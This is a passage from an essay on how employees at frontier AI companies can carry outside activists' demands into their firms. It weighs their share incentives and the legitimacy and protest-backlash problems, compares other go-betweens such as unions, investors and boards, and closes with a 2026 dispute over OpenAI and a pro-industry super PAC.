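Employees of frontier AI companies often own a good deal of their employer, so critics suspect they will settle for too little. But if a concession cost a $500 billion company $290 million, as in the worked example, an engineer with $3 million in shares would lose only about $1,700. She would lose $1.5 million if the company fired her while half of her shares had yet to vest.

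The main danger is that an insider will be afraid to push for a concession, even if winning it would cost her little. Faster vesting and a rule that staff keep their shares if dismissed could help. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta had offered researchers packages they could turn into cash, sometimes within months, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had talked of going public within a year or two. Staff who have cashed out are freer to object, but until then many have a reason to keep quiet a little longer. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon both left without waiting for the money, but a strategy that relies on such people will have few of them.

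#### Nobody elected them

Pentagon officials objected to a company dictating how the government may use AI, and they could raise the same objection to its engineers doing so. AI company employees are also unusually well paid and highly educated, and judging by the donations at OpenAI, they lean towards stricter regulation than their bosses do.

Whether employee activism overrides democratic decisions depends on what employees demand. Engineers who refuse to build something leave the government free to buy it elsewhere, and those who ask for legislation leave the decision to elected politicians. The objection is also weaker when the customer is not a democracy. In August 2018 the press revealed Project Dragonfly, Google's secret plan for a censored search engine in China, which no voters had asked for, and employees opposed it in an open letter.

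Reis replies more generally that official rules will tend to be weak because governments rely on AI companies for economic and military strength. She concludes that worker pressure should supplement regulation. The employees who circulated the Dragonfly letter would probably have agreed. According to Belfield, two of them wrote that staff organising against each dubious project "cannot be our only safeguard" and amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

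#### They make the company look better

A partial concession can hurt the cause of outsiders who want AI companies to stop what they are doing, because a company that has just agreed to a review body can tell lawmakers it is already dealing with the problem. Respected researchers who stay also attract other researchers, just as David Robinson's long service helped OpenAI's safety reports look credible.

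Employees cannot fully stand in for outside groups, because the two want different things. Someone who thinks that superintelligent AI will kill everyone gains little from better contract terms. Employees can limit the damage by saying publicly what a concession leaves out and by refusing to claim that it satisfies anyone but themselves. The concession then gives the company less of the legitimacy it wants in return, so the company may offer less.

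#### Protest can close the channel

Google shut many of its internal forums after the Project Maven protests, and Pentagon officials became wary of Google partly because its staff had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Quieter employees lost access because of what their more vocal colleagues did. Radicals have harmed moderates in this way before. Grandy and Hiatt cite research finding that the media "tarred" British animal rights campaigners with the same brush, whatever their tactics.

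Their own study of campaigns against new American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019 helps explain when this happens. Environmentalists, anglers and hunters were trying to stop regulators from licensing the plants. Combining radical and moderate tactics hurt the power companies when regulators had wide discretion, but helped the companies when regulators had little. Officials with discretion have to answer to the public for their choices, so pressure works on them.

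An executive who can still amend a contract is roughly in the first position, and one whose customer accepts no changes is closer to the second. The comparison is loose because a regulator fears for its reputation as a fair judge, while an executive also has profits to protect. But it suggests that employees should protest before a contract is signed, and that a public campaign afterwards may mostly lose them access.

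### Other go-betweens

Employees are not the only people who could carry an outside group's demand into a company.

| Go-between | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | Access, technical knowledge, work they can withdraw | No mandate from outsiders, and the company can dismiss them |
| Former employees | Freedom to speak, credibility with the press | No access, and knowledge that goes out of date |
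| Embedded outside evaluators | Access, testing skills, a different employer | Present at the company's invitation |
| Unions | A mandate from members, strikes, a right to bargain once recognised | No right to bargain over customers unless the employer agrees |
| Investors | Votes, and a stake the company cannot cancel | Little technical knowledge, usually a minority |
| Board members | Legal authority over executives | Dependence on staff and investors who may side with the executives |

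Former employees make the best witnesses. Fortune (2024) quoted Kokotajlo, who called the race to build general AI "reckless", and OpenAI gave the sort of reply a company gives any critic, that it would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Former employees can make a refusal more damaging to the company, but they can no longer put pressure on executives by threatening to quit.

Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's do at Anthropic, are better placed to check whether it keeps a promise than to persuade it to make one. They can look at evidence that journalists cannot, and their careers do not depend on the company. If they started bargaining on behalf of protesters, the company would have a good excuse to end their access.

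Investors are harder to silence than employees because a company can't fire them. Microsoft's shareholders have kept asking about surveillance since 2025, but those who filed that year's proposal held only a tiny part of the company and got their information largely from the press.

A board has the most authority of any insiders, but OpenAI's experience shows its limits. The directors who removed Altman had the legal right to do so. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the affair, after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, changed sides. A board that wanted to accept outsiders' demands against its executives' wishes would need to know that the staff would stay.

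### Insiders who draft, outsiders who press and check

Together, these go-betweens can supply what employees lack. A 2026 dispute at OpenAI shows how this might work and where it can go wrong.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, and it backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. It had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. OpenAI staff disliked this, and at the tense meeting in May they pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the group. On 1 June OpenAI said in a post that no outside political group spoke for it. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, showed staff the post in advance, according to Lovely (2026) in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

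Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to donate more "at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports the message, which became public only at the end of September.

The post is a statement (level one on the concession scale). Brockman's choice was a single decision (level three), though it concerned his own money and he left himself room to change his mind. The reason he gave is unusually direct evidence that employees mattered. However, the second payment was due by the end of March and had already failed to arrive when staff met Lehane, which is some evidence against their influence. A rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI, which is probably right, though it had an interest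 in claiming a victory. Leading the Future lost $25 million but still had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Stan.

Employees then welcomed the statement. One alignment researcher said he was happy with it, and another staff member said they could now show it to people in Congress. But on 3 May, Nathan Leamer, who ran an advocacy group linked to the super PAC, had told reporters at Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that OpenAI was one of his four funders. When they later asked him who did what, he said that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and the super PAC both denied that the company had provided funding. People in AI policy also believed that Lehane had picked one of the super PAC's two leaders, which neither organisation denied when asked. Staff had won the statement, but it took reporters with sources outside the company to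 test it.

The episode also led some employees to act as outsiders. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven of them gave more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favor stricter safety rules. This news came out in July, so it cannot explain Brockman's June decision. The employees' donations followed the logic of the bidding model. In the online experiment, donors moved money from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one because a stronger threat also meant the cooperative activist could get more.

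A deliberate version of this arrangement would have four steps:

1. Outside groups publish the terms on which they would end their campaign.
2. Employees turn those terms into a clause or procedure that the company could adopt, and say publicly what it leaves out.
3. Customers, investors or lawmakers keep up the cost of refusing until the company adopts it.
4. An evaluator, a reporter or a court checks whether the company complies.

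Employees can't guarantee how much outside pressure will end if the company yields. If campaigners publish the terms on which they would stop, executives no longer have to guess. In the worked example, if the published terms brought back 90 percent of the boycotting customers instead of half, refusing would cost the company $304 million and yielding would cost $290 million, so it would agree. The campaigners would have to intend to honor the terms, and a loose movement may have nobody who can promise that everyone will stop.

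The campaign for same-sex partner benefits is the nearest precedent. Employee networks made a specific request and knew how to implement it inside each company, while San Francisco's rule for city contractors added a financial cost for refusing and a means of enforcement.

Standing in for outside groups through private meetings would be dangerous for employees. One of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 said he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Published terms avoid some of that risk, because an employee can cite a public document without having spoken to anyone who wrote it.

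Outsiders also have to be willing to act. In February 2026, two days before Anthropic's deadline, Turner asked the leaders of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to support Anthropic's position publicly. He says they promised their members a poll on it but never held one. He then wrote his framework anyway and took it to Google's executives without an outside campaign to support it.
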